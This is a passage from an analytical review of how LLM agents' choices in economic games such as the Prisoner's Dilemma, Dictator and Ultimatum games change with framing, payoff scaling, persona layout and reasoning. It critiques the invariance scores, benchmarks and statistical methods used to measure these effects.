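Dong and colleagues point out that the four tasks with the largest distances are those that bring to mind fairness, cooperation or reciprocity. This is a plausible explanation, but these tasks also have hundreds or thousands of possible answers, which by itself raises the distance.

The calculation sorts the predictions into 20 bins but does not group the actions. With only two actions, many differences cancel out. If one case that ended in action A moves from bin 3 to bin 4 and another from bin 4 to bin 3, the distance stays the same. When nearly every answer is a different dollar amount, the differences don't cancel, so the distance is the share of cases in which the two rules' predictions land in different bins. Grouping the dollar answers into tenths of the available money before calculating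 the distance would make the tasks easier to compare.

### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning lowered the mean distance from 0.373 to 0.326. Most of that improvement came from the payoff-table task, where the distance fell by about 80%. On the other six tasks, it fell by only about 0.01 on average.

The models' choices in the payoff tables also suggest that reasoning helped. Dong and colleagues counted how often a model picked an action that belongs to at least one Nash equilibrium. Without reasoning, the four models did so 64% to 85% of the time. The weakest was barely better than chance, since a coin toss would succeed 62.5% of the time with random payoffs, because in a quarter of such games both of the player's actions belong to some equilibrium. With reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano reached 94%, and the other three models ranged from 73% to 82%.

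Reasoning made portability worse in the Ultimatum game, raising the distance by 0.206 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.154 for Llama-3.1-70B. Fairness was mentioned in 89% of the answers that included reasoning. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify the influence of the story as well as that of the payoffs. The Ultimatum stories contain details that reasoning could amplify, such as a research grant in one and an advance for a co-authored book in another.

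Attention to the numbers isn't enough to prevent the problem. Dong and colleagues argue that tasks tend to be more portable when the reasoning mentions the payoffs more consistently, but their figures only partly support this. The reasoning covered 99% of the relevant numbers in the public goods game and 96% in the trust game, yet both had large distances. The beauty contest had the lowest coverage, 73%, but only a middling distance.

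DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did well on the three tasks it was given. Its distances were 0.049 for lotteries, 0.129 for the beauty contest and 0.049 for payoff tables, compared with 0.025, 0.161 and 0.031 for the best results from other models. It did not play any of the four games with the largest distances, so its results don't show whether stronger reasoning would help where portability was worst.

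Reasoning models are also more consistent in choices between lotteries, outside games. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and found that the order of the options and a gain or loss framing hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones. Comparisons of related open models suggested that the main difference was training in mathematical reasoning. Asking for more explanation was less dependable, since models usually came closest to maximising their average payoff when asked for a one-sentence justification, rather than a mathematical one or none.

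Even fairly recent models can be very sensitive to wording when they answer without thinking first. In Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, six models answering this way, with no further information about the options, chose the safe one 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the text described losses rather than gains.

The benefit of reasoning is less clear when the answer cannot be calculated. Sun and colleagues found that turning on a thinking mode increased the effect of the shopping cues on choices in two of the four Qwen 3 models they tested and did not reduce it in the others. In the Dictator game, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that thinking models gave more money when the experimenters induced sadness, while models without thinking responded less consistently. Reasoning may even make a model respond more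 to a frame. When *SODE* (2026) encouraged models to take a long-term view in a repeated game, the reasoning model's cooperation changed markedly, while the instruction-tuned model's hardly changed. That frame gave advice relevant to the game, so the response was not necessarily a mistake.

### Dependence on the fitted rule

The distance depends on both the agent and the regression. When Dong and colleagues kept the agents' answers the same but replaced the linear rule with more flexible ones, the mean distance rose from 0.349 to 0.372 with a polynomial, to 0.472 and 0.494 with two versions of boosted decision trees, and to 0.611 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

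Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the linear rule did not create the effect, and that flexible rules often reveal more of it. But the transported rule's typical error was about 2% larger than the benchmark's for all four flexible rules, even the random forest, which had a much larger distance. Tree-based rules make predictions in steps, so a small change in the height of a step can move a whole group of cases into another bin. This probably explains some of the increase in distance.

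Economists face a related problem in predicting human choices. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, trained prediction methods on one set of data and tested them on another. Simple economic models of risk-taking transferred more reliably than two machine-learning algorithms. A review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), adds that the algorithms predicted better within a single setting, while the economic model predicted better when the training and test lotteries differed. Dong and colleagues count poor transfer against the agent rather than, as in this research, against the prediction method. That is fair only if the method would transfer well for an agent that ignores frames.

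A simple rule, by contrast, can miss real changes in behaviour. In a two-player table, which payoffs matter most to a player depends on what the co-player is likely to do. A linear rule cannot represent this because it gives each payoff a fixed weight. If an agent considers the co-player's incentives under one frame and ignores them under another, the weights on the agent's own payoffs may change only modestly. A small distance therefore doesn't establish that behaviour is the same.

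### Noise in the benchmark

Even a perfectly portable agent would get a distance above zero, because the two regressions use different samples. Dong and colleagues do not report how large this noise floor is, and it could be large. Suppose an agent in the Dictator game gives half of its money on average, with a random scatter of $100. The money ranges from $250 to $2,000, as in their experiment, so each of the 20 prediction bins is about $44 wide. If the benchmark regression uses 50 answers, its predictions will typically be off by about $16, enough to move roughly a third of the cases into another bin. The distance would then be about 0.36 even with no framing effect, compared with about 0.08 if the regression used 1,000 answers.

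Sample size could also distort the comparison between reasoning and direct answers. Dong and colleagues report that extraction failed for 0.0107% of the answers with reasoning, 0.0022% of those without it, and 0.0103% overall. The overall rate implies that about 95% of the answers came from the reasoning condition. If the regressions used the data in the same proportions, the direct-answer rules were estimated from far fewer answers, and noise alone would make their distances larger.

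A separate check makes it unlikely that noise explains everything. Dong and colleagues compared a regression on payoffs alone with one that also included each answer's frame. On held-out answers, including the frame increased the share of variation explained by 7.6 percentage points without reasoning and 3.4 points with it. For payoff tables, the gain fell from 18.4 points to 1.7 with reasoning. Noise would not normally improve predictions of held-out answers, so the frames did affect choices, and reasoning did reduce that effect for payoff tables. However, this check detects only shifts in average behaviour, so it would find nothing in the opening example, where the agent cooperates 40% of the time in both frames.

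A tester can estimate the noise floor by shuffling the frame labels, while keeping each set of payoffs with its answers, and repeating the whole procedure. The resulting distances show what to expect if the frame has no effect. The difference in prediction error is also worth reporting. In the main experiment, the transported linear rule's typical error was about 1% larger than the benchmark's with reasoning and 3% larger without it. The largest gap for any task, in the Ultimatum game, was under 4%. These figures can look reassuring partly because most of the error comes from the agent's own randomness. The error would rise by about 4% if the two rules' predictions differed by a little over a quarter of the benchmark's typical error.

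### The frames and models in the experiment

ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the frames. Forty rewrites of one template by one model are probably more alike than the messages a deployed agent will receive, so the results could understate how much behaviour varies in use. Some rewrites may also have changed the game, as with the business partner in the trust game. In the Dictator game, the money is a performance bonus in one frame and the surplus from a research project in another. The second prompt says that the player may use the money personally, but a model could still reasonably treat the surplus differently from a bonus.

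In one payoff-table frame, two cafés choose between high and low prices, but the payoffs are random and often contradict the story. For example, cutting prices may earn less than keeping them high even when the rival's prices are high. An agent that follows the story in such a case is ignoring the payoffs it was given, so a large distance would correctly indicate a problem.

The four main models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025. Newer models may be more portable, especially on tasks that reasoning can solve, but size and recency don't guarantee it. In the shopping experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to the cues more strongly on average than the much smaller Qwen 3 32B.

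## Testing invariance in repeated games by changing only the payoff units

In a repeated game, an agent reacts to earlier moves, so a frame that changes only its first move can change the rest of the game. The size of the effect depends on the agent's strategy. Suppose two copies of an agent play each other, and each cooperates in the first round with probability 1 under one frame and 0.8 under another. If they then cooperate only as long as nobody has defected, their later cooperation rate is 1 under the first frame and 0.8², or 0.64, under the second, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.36. If they instead follow Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which repeats an action when the co-player cooperated and changes it otherwise, both cooperate from the third round on under either frame, and the gap disappears.

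A tester can compute an invariance score from first moves, from cooperation rates over whole games, or from the strategies the agents seem to follow. First moves show the direct effect of the frame, because the agents have no history to react to yet. Cooperation rates over whole games also reflect how earlier moves affect later ones, which matters to anyone using the agent. Strategies would explain the most, but a tester can rarely identify an agent's strategy from a short game.

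### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number avoids the risks of rewording. An agent that seeks only to maximize its average payoff should behave exactly as before. Han, Huynh and colleagues ran an unusually clean test of this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

Han and colleagues used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma told as a criminal interrogation. The payoffs are penalties, which each agent is prompted to minimise. In the original units, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 6 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its co-player gets 10. They multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

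Five commercial models each played against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line in the prompt told each agent it was cooperative or selfish, giving four possible pairings. Playing ten games for every combination produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The test is cheap to repeat, since the full set cost about $4 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for Grok 4.20, the most expensive model.

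The table shows the scales at which each model cooperated least and most. The last column applies the formula of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues to the cooperation rates at those two scales.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 (scale 0.25) | 0.452 (scale 1) | 0.081 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 (scale 100) | 0.494 (scale 0.1) | 0.095 | 0.99 |
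| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 (scale 1,000) | 0.872 (scale 0.25) | 0.190 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 (scale 0.01) | 0.680 (scale 5) | 0.243 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 (scale 0.01) | 0.910 (scale 2) | 0.636 | 0.67 |

Han and colleagues ran a permutation test on the range, shuffling the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0005. Claude's p-value was 0.0025. Judging by the published confidence intervals, sampling variation alone would give Claude a range of about 0.05, so much of its 0.081 is probably noise.

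Grok's cooperation rate varied widely with the payoff scale, but the pattern is hard to explain as a response to stakes. The rate was 0.82 at a scale of 0.25, 0.63 at 0.5 and 0.81 at 1, and it dropped again at 100 before recovering at 1,000. These dips are too big to be sampling error. If Grok took larger penalties more seriously, its cooperation rate would move in one direction as the scale increased. Grok seems to react to particular numbers instead.

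The models produced only about two tokens per decision, so they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning greatly reduced framing effects in the payoff-table task of Dong and colleagues, and it might do the same here.

### Personas, languages and misleading averages

The persona had opposite effects at different scales. The table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

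| Model | Scales of 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales the effect reversed in Claude and Gemini and roughly vanished in GPT. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated less when called selfish, as expected, at every scale. Han and colleagues left it out of their main results because its provider offered only a preview version, which might change.

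These reversals make the overall ranges misleadingly small. As the payoff scale increased from 0.1 to 1, Gemini's cooperation rate rose from about 40% to 89% under the cooperative persona and fell from about 98% to 65% under the selfish one. Averaged over the two personas, the rate rose only from 69% to 77%.

Effects in different languages can cancel out in the same way. Claude cooperated 65% of the time in French at the smallest scale and 33% at a scale of 0.5, but in Arabic its rate rose from 35% to 48% between the same scales. With all languages pooled, its range is 0.081, which is smaller than in any single language. Some of that difference is noise, because each combination of language and scale has only 40 games. But noise can't explain Grok's results in English, where its cooperation rate went from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest.

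Pooling the models hides even more of the variation across payoff scales. The models' cooperation rates have an average range of 0.249 across scales, but the range of their average rate is only 0.154, because six of the ten pairs of models tended to move in opposite directions as the scale changed. When Grok was removed from an analysis of average rates for each model, language and scale, the other four models shared no significant effect of scale, although each had shown a significant effect on its own in the permutation test.

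The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, which complicates the comparison of languages. Han and colleagues kept this mistake so that their prompts would match an earlier framework's. An agent that treats the numbers as rewards is playing a different game, in which the action that counts as cooperation earns 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. That action is then dominant, so a purely selfish agent would look perfectly cooperative. Comparing scales within one language is safer because the mistake is the same at every scale, but a model might still resolve the conflict differently when the numbers are large.

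The same confusion could explain the persona results for Qwen and Grok. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt described it as cooperative and 80% when the prompt described it as selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the crime story leaves it unclear whether a cooperative suspect helps the accomplice or the interrogator. A model that mistook penalties for rewards would show the same reversal, because it would see the cooperative action as the selfish one. Asking the models which outcome was best for them would have helped to separate these explanations.

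### First moves and inferred strategies

The units affected behaviour in the first round, before the players had any history. Grok's first-round range across the ten scales was 0.76, compared with 0.62 over the later rounds, and Gemini's was 0.37, compared with 0.19. The first-round rates are based on a ninth as many decisions, which inflates their ranges somewhat. Qwen was the exception, since its first-round range was 0.05 and could easily be chance. For the other four models, a score based on whole games would probably understate the direct effect of the units.

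To infer strategies, Han and colleagues compared each agent's ten moves with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, and Tit-for-Tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the co-player's last move. The result can be ambiguous because several rules can fit the same game. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, fit every rule except always defect. When a game fit none of the rules, they used a small neural network trained on simulated play to find the closest one.

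By this measure, the share of Grok's play that most resembled constant defection fell from 67% at the smallest scale to 9% at the largest, and GPT's fell from 46% to 18%. The labels for the two more complicated rules are much weaker evidence, because about 95% of the Tit-for-Tat labels and 97% of the Win-Stay-Lose-Shift labels were given to play that no rule fitted exactly. An invariance score computed from these labels would partly measure the network's guesses.

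An early difference might persist because all five models followed their own previous action more closely than the co-player's. Qwen was about 75 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it had cooperated in the previous round, but about 10 points less likely if its co-player had. Pooling the two personas may account for much of the 75-point difference, since the same calculation would give about 54 points even if Qwen ignored the history and cooperated at its average rate for each persona.

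### Why a rational agent might fail the test

The prediction of zero effect assumes that only the penalties matter to the agent. The crime story and the persona don't scale with the penalties, so an agent that gives them some weight may have good reason to change its choice when the scale changes. Suppose an agent counts betraying an accomplice as equivalent to a penalty of 1. In a single round, defecting saves it 2 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, so it should defect at the original scale. At a scale of 0.1, defecting saves only 0.2 or 0.4, so it should cooperate, and it would fail the test even though its preferences are consistent. GPT and Grok, the two models with the largest ranges, don't fit this pattern, because they cooperated least at the smallest scale.

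Rescaling payoffs also changes how the numbers are written. Decimals such as 0.06 are less common as payoffs than whole numbers, and a model splits them into different tokens. When Han and colleagues wrote the penalties with three decimal places instead of two, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rate changed by about 0.01, whereas increasing the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 0.10. This rules out only one formatting explanation in one model. Writing the same penalties in words or scientific notation would be a broader check, and ranking the outcomes without giving numbers would show whether the models need numbers to behave this way.

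### Three descriptions of one repeated game

Two audits of social simulations tested wording more directly. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma under three framings. The canonical framing named the game and called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moralised framing offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The risk framing described cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

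They also tested a change that should matter even less, by writing the agent's persona as prose, a bulleted list or a table. In the persona, they told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The table below shows the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points, based on 30 games per version.

| Model | Framing of the game | Layout of the persona |
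|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 (not significant) | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

All three framings have the same payoffs, number of rounds and goal of maximising one's own points, so they are strictly payoff-equivalent, but they give the agent different information. Naming the Prisoner's Dilemma encourages a textbook answer, and the word "exploit" carries a moral judgement about an action. The risk framing is misleading for a single round, where defecting is dominant and so has the better worst case (1 point instead of 0). Over ten rounds it is more defensible, because defecting may provoke retaliation.

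In the later results, moral language raised cooperation by 19 points in GPT-5.2 and 2 points in DeepSeek. It had no significant effect in Claude or Gemini, and Gemini's estimate was negative. The group's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), had called the increase in cooperation under the moralised framing the most consistent pattern, but it concentrated on GPT-5.2.

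The layout results are more worrying because the three versions of the persona have nearly the same content. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the prose version, 23% with the bulleted list and 97% with the table. A tester who compared only the prose and table versions would have found almost perfect invariance.

The size of these effects also depends on the opponent. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparisons with four fixed programs as opponents: Tit-for-Tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. For GPT-5.2, the effect of moral language averaged 12 points against the programs and was 19 points between two copies of the model. For Claude, it averaged 6 points against the programs and was 1 point between copies. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed between the prose and table versions by an average of 59 points against the programs, but by only 1 point between copies.

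Interaction can't fully explain that last result. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 more points per round with the table than with prose. That is the full difference between defecting (5 points) and cooperating (3 points), so with the table it must have defected in almost every round, including the first. Against a copy of itself it cooperated in 97% of rounds, which would be impossible if it had always opened by defecting. An agent can't tell the two opponents apart before the first move, so something else in the prompts or settings probably differed. A tester who wants to know whether interaction amplifies a framing effect should keep the first prompt identical for every opponent.

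### Six framings with and without messages

An agent can also score high on invariance by behaving strangely in the same way under every framing. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight under six framings, for 19,200 ten-round games in total. In half of the games, the agents exchanged a short message before each round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs.

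Lorè and colleagues found that agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. This measures steadiness within a game, not invariance across frames, but the frame did affect the result. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and frame, and less steady in five, all of which used the friendship or teamwork frame.

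Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action after every round in 91.5% of cases. In Prisoner's Delight, where cooperation is dominant, it cooperated in half of the rounds and earned 2.4 points per round, compared with 4.7 out of a possible 5 with messages. An agent that always alternates over ten rounds has a cooperation rate of 0.5 under every frame and in every game, so an invariance score based on whole-game cooperation rates would be a perfect 1. Comparing first moves could show whether the agent starts with a different action under different frames.

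The messages seem to have had an effect partly because they added text to the prompt. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the co-player's message with unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and the number of sides on a square, Qwen's predicted rate of switching fell by 7 percentage points, compared with 13 with the real message. They also note that alternation could come from a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter, which would have little to do with strategy.

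The six framings are closer to equivalent than those in the 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari. Every prompt now states that points are the only measure of success and that the number of rounds is unknown. The friends prompt asks the agent to maximise its own satisfaction score instead of doing what is best for the friendship. But some prompts still hint at how to play. For example, the team version says the agent must coordinate with its colleague.

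The relationship also gives the agent a reason to expect different behaviour from the co-player. A close friend may seem more likely to return a favour than a rival chief executive. These expectations matter even in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the game may continue. A tester can remove most of this ambiguity by using a fixed program such as Tit-for-Tat as the co-player and describing its rule in every prompt.

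## Comparing scores across models, games and contexts

A difference between one model's invariance score of 0.9 and another's of 0.8 means little unless both were tested with the same frames, games, number of trials, distance measure, and decoding settings, such as temperature and the amount of reasoning. Changing any one of these can move a score by more than the gap between two models. For example, GPT-3.5's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma score 0.93 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence but 0.76 with total variation distance.

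Comparing models' scores requires testing them with the same kinds of frames, as well as the same number. In the repeated games that Ye and colleagues ran, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of four models to the layout of its persona and the least sensitive to the framing of the game. They also changed how the prompt presented earlier rounds, using a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation varied the most across these formats, by 14 percentage points, but this range was not statistically significant, while GPT-5.2's range of 6 points was. A ranking of the four models by "sensitivity to presentation" would therefore depend on which of these changes the test included.

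Some studies use measures that can't be converted into an invariance score. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, told six models that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces, but left the board unchanged. Qwen-Plus changed 33% of its decisions, DeepSeek-Chat changed 20%, and the other four changed between 0% and 6%. An invariance score based on the overall share of each type of move could miss these changes if they cancelled out. A change rate would include them, but it also counts decisions that would have changed if the model had simply seen the same prompt again. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) measured the quality of play. It described the payoffs of an auction in five ways, such as gains, and found that none of the rewordings consistently improved the models' play, but this doesn't measure how far their bids moved.

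### What an average over games hides

LLaMa-2's average score of 0.62 is higher than GPT-4's 0.50, but LLaMa-2 is ahead only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, where GPT-4 scores near 0. GPT-4 would rank higher if those two games together made up less than about a quarter of the average instead of half. Neither weighting is correct in general, so a firm choosing between the models would need to know which kind of game its agent will mostly play.

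GPT-4's high scores in the other two games, 0.91 in the Stag Hunt and 1.00 in Prisoner's Delight, are partly due to the choice of frames. In the business frame, it already cooperated in 82% of Stag Hunt trials and all Prisoner's Delight trials, so a friendlier frame could raise its cooperation by at most 18 percentage points in the Stag Hunt and not at all in Prisoner's Delight. A hostile frame, such as rivalry, might have lowered it in both games. The perfect score in Prisoner's Delight therefore shows only that the friendship frame did not change GPT-4's play.

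### Whether the game or the context predicts choices

Lorè and Heydari asked whether the game or the context (their word for the frame) better predicts a model's choices. They found that context mattered more for GPT-3.5 and the game mattered more for GPT-4. This seems to contradict the invariance scores, because GPT-3.5 has the highest score of the three models, at 0.95, and GPT-4 has the lowest.

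Their method is called dominance analysis. They first fitted a logit regression for each model, which predicts the probability of cooperation from nine yes-or-no variables, one for each of the four games and five contexts. To measure the importance of a variable v, the analysis takes a set S of the other variables and records how much R² rises when v joins them. R² here measures how much better the regression predicts than a constant guess would. The analysis does this for every possible S, averages the gains among sets of the same size, and then averages over the nine sizes:

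importance of v = (1/9) Σ (average of R²(S with v) − R²(S) over all S of size k), for k from 0 to 8.

Averaging in this way avoids giving a variable too much or too little credit because of the order in which variables enter the regression. The nine gains add up to the R² of the full regression. The preprint by Lorè and Heydari lists them for each variable, which gives these averages and totals:

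| Model | Average gain per game | Average gain per context | Total for games | Total for contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 | 0.631 | 0.246 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.225 | 0.232 |

An average context is about three times as important as an average game for GPT-3.5, and about a third as important for GPT-4. But the total importance of contexts is six times as large for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5. Context matters more than the game for GPT-3.5 only because the game has even less effect on its choices. Context and game together explain about 5% of the variation in GPT-3.5's choices and 88% of the variation in GPT-4's. Most of GPT-3.5's variation is between repeated trials of the same prompt.

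The cooperation rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recovered show the same thing in more familiar units. Changing the frame from business to friends raised GPT-3.5's cooperation by 22 percentage points on average, while changing the game within either frame moved it by no more than 11. For GPT-4, changing the frame moved cooperation by 54 points on average. Changing the game moved it by 100 points in the business frame and 1 point in the friends frame. GPT-3.5 therefore does better on an invariance score, which measures the absolute size of the frame effect, but GPT-4 does better on dominance analysis, which compares the frame effect with the game effect.

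The number of contexts also matters. Lorè and Heydari used all five, whereas the invariance scores compare only business and friends. The friends context alone accounts for about two thirds of the total for contexts in GPT-4's regression. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 nearly always defected outside the friends context, apart from some cooperation in the environmental negotiation. If it had always defected outside the friends context, only four of the ten pairs of contexts would differ, and averaging over all ten would give a score of 0.62 instead of 0.05. Taking the worst pair would still give 0.05.

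Dominance analysis also has weaknesses. Lorè and Heydari compared averages, which make LLaMa-2 appear to be driven more by games than by contexts. Totals make it appear to be driven very slightly more by contexts, because there are five contexts and only four games. The regression also gives each game and each context a single effect, so it can't represent GPT-4's tendency to distinguish between games in business but not among friends. The analysis works well for finding out what a model responds to but poorly for ranking models by robustness, because a model could move up the ranking by reacting more strongly to the game without becoming any less sensitive to the frame.

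### Adding payoffs to stories and removing the stories

Much newer models show the same dependence on the game. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario presents a two-player game as a high-stakes story, such as one about an arms race or the release of an unsafe product. Each of the 15 models tested chose an action for both players separately. The benchmark reports how often the resulting pairs of actions form a Nash equilibrium and how often they give the two players the highest total payoff.

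The original stories describe the outcomes in words only. For the 14 models tested both ways, adding the payoff numbers raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered welfare-maximising play by 10.6 points, averaged over the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, but hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. It rose in Grok 4.1 Fast.

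Removing the story had a far larger effect. When 14 models saw only a payoff table with actions labelled A and B, they chose the equilibrium in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemma games on average. All but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so at least 93% of the time. The table below shows the change in welfare-maximising play, in percentage points, from the story to the bare payoff table. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match but each prefers a different option. In Coordination, they only need to match. No Conflict has one action that is best for everyone.

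| Game | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −47 | −98 | −59 | −2 |
| Chicken | +2 | +2 | +3 | +38 |
| Battle of the Sexes | −23 | −57 | −17 | −36 |
| Stag Hunt | −11 | +20 | +9 | +17 |
| Coordination | +18 | +8 | +18 | +11 |
| No Conflict | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's average change over the six games is only −8 points, because gains in some games offset the large loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Grok's average is +5, although two of its changes are larger than 35 points. Averaging over models also hides large differences. The drop in No Conflict comes almost entirely from Llama 3.2 3B, which went from always playing correctly to never doing so. It also went to 100% mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and perfect matching in Coordination. A model that always picked the same action label would produce this pattern,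 so Llama's apparent move towards rational play in the Prisoner's Dilemma probably reflects a bias towards one label.

These percentages describe pairs of choices, so they can't be compared directly with cooperation rates for a single player. If two copies of a model each independently cooperate 90% of the time, both cooperate in 81% of games, and if that rate falls to 70%, both cooperate in only 49%. A 20-point drop in the individual rate therefore produces a 32-point drop in the rate of mutual cooperation.

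Counting each mixed outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma as one cooperator and one defector gives approximate rates for individual choices. Under the formula of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, these rates give invariance scores between story and bare table of about 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.52 for GPT-5.2 and 0.97 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok scores highest because it defected in nearly every story, as it did with the bare table.

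Sampling noise can't explain shifts of this size. Each model answered each scenario once, at the temperature its provider recommended (1 for most models). When 13 of the models were run five times on 278 scenarios, a model's overall welfare score typically varied by less than 2 points between runs. The other two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, could not be rerun because their providers had withdrawn them. Testers who want to compare later models with today's should therefore keep the raw choices as well as the scores.

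### Why explicit payoffs are not a pure reframing

Adding numbers to a story gives the model new information. The stories rank the outcomes from best to worst for each player, which is enough to show that defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, however, a model often needs the numbers to find the outcome with the highest total payoff. Mutual cooperation has the highest total in 61% of the Chicken scenarios and ties for it in another 33%, but in the remaining 6% the total is higher when only one player gives way.

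Payoff numbers can also narrow what a model takes into account. In one scenario, two psychiatrists at different hospitals must decide whether to rush patients through consent for a drug trial. The payoffs belong to the psychiatrists, but much of the possible harm falls on the patients. A model that cares about the patients has a reason to cooperate in the story. A payoff table suggests that only the psychiatrists' results count, and the bare table omits the patients altogether. A model that changes its behaviour may therefore be responding reasonably to a different problem. This applies to Claude Opus 4.5's 98-point shift as much as to the smaller shifts.

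A model may also fail to recognise the game from the story. GPT-5.1 classified the games correctly 97% of the time, GPT-4o 73%, and Llama 3.2 3B only 11%. Adding payoffs may correct a weak model's misunderstanding, but for a strong model it mostly changes the emphasis. The same pair of frames can therefore test different things in different models, even with identical settings.

*GT-HarmBench* also tested the effect of option order, using 180 Coordination scenarios with explicit payoffs. Pairs of players chose matching options about 85% of the time in the default order and 10.5 percentage points less often when the order was random. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 3 to 6 points, while Qwen3 30B lost 21. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, about the rate expected from random choice.

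Reordering the options leaves the payoffs unchanged, but choosing the first option is a sensible way to coordinate if both players see the same list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave this reason in one of its published answers. Random ordering can remove that shared cue, so some of the loss comes from coordination being harder. To isolate order bias, a tester could repeat the experiment in Prisoner's Delight, where the best action doesn't depend on guessing what the co-player will do.

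### A vote described in two ways

The largest comparison by number of models is *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, in which Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a single question about a vote. Everyone chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die only if fewer than half of the voters choose B.

The first prompt said directly that choosing A guarantees survival and choosing B may be fatal. The second said that if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and if most choose B, everyone will survive. Each model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.1, with no system prompt and no memory of earlier answers. The models chose B in 4.3% of 1,640 answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of 1,640 answers to the second.

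| Family | Models | Chose B, individual survival | Chose B, majority outcome | No valid choice, each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 2%, 0% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 25%, 29% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 2%, 9% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 14%, 13% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 0%, 0% |

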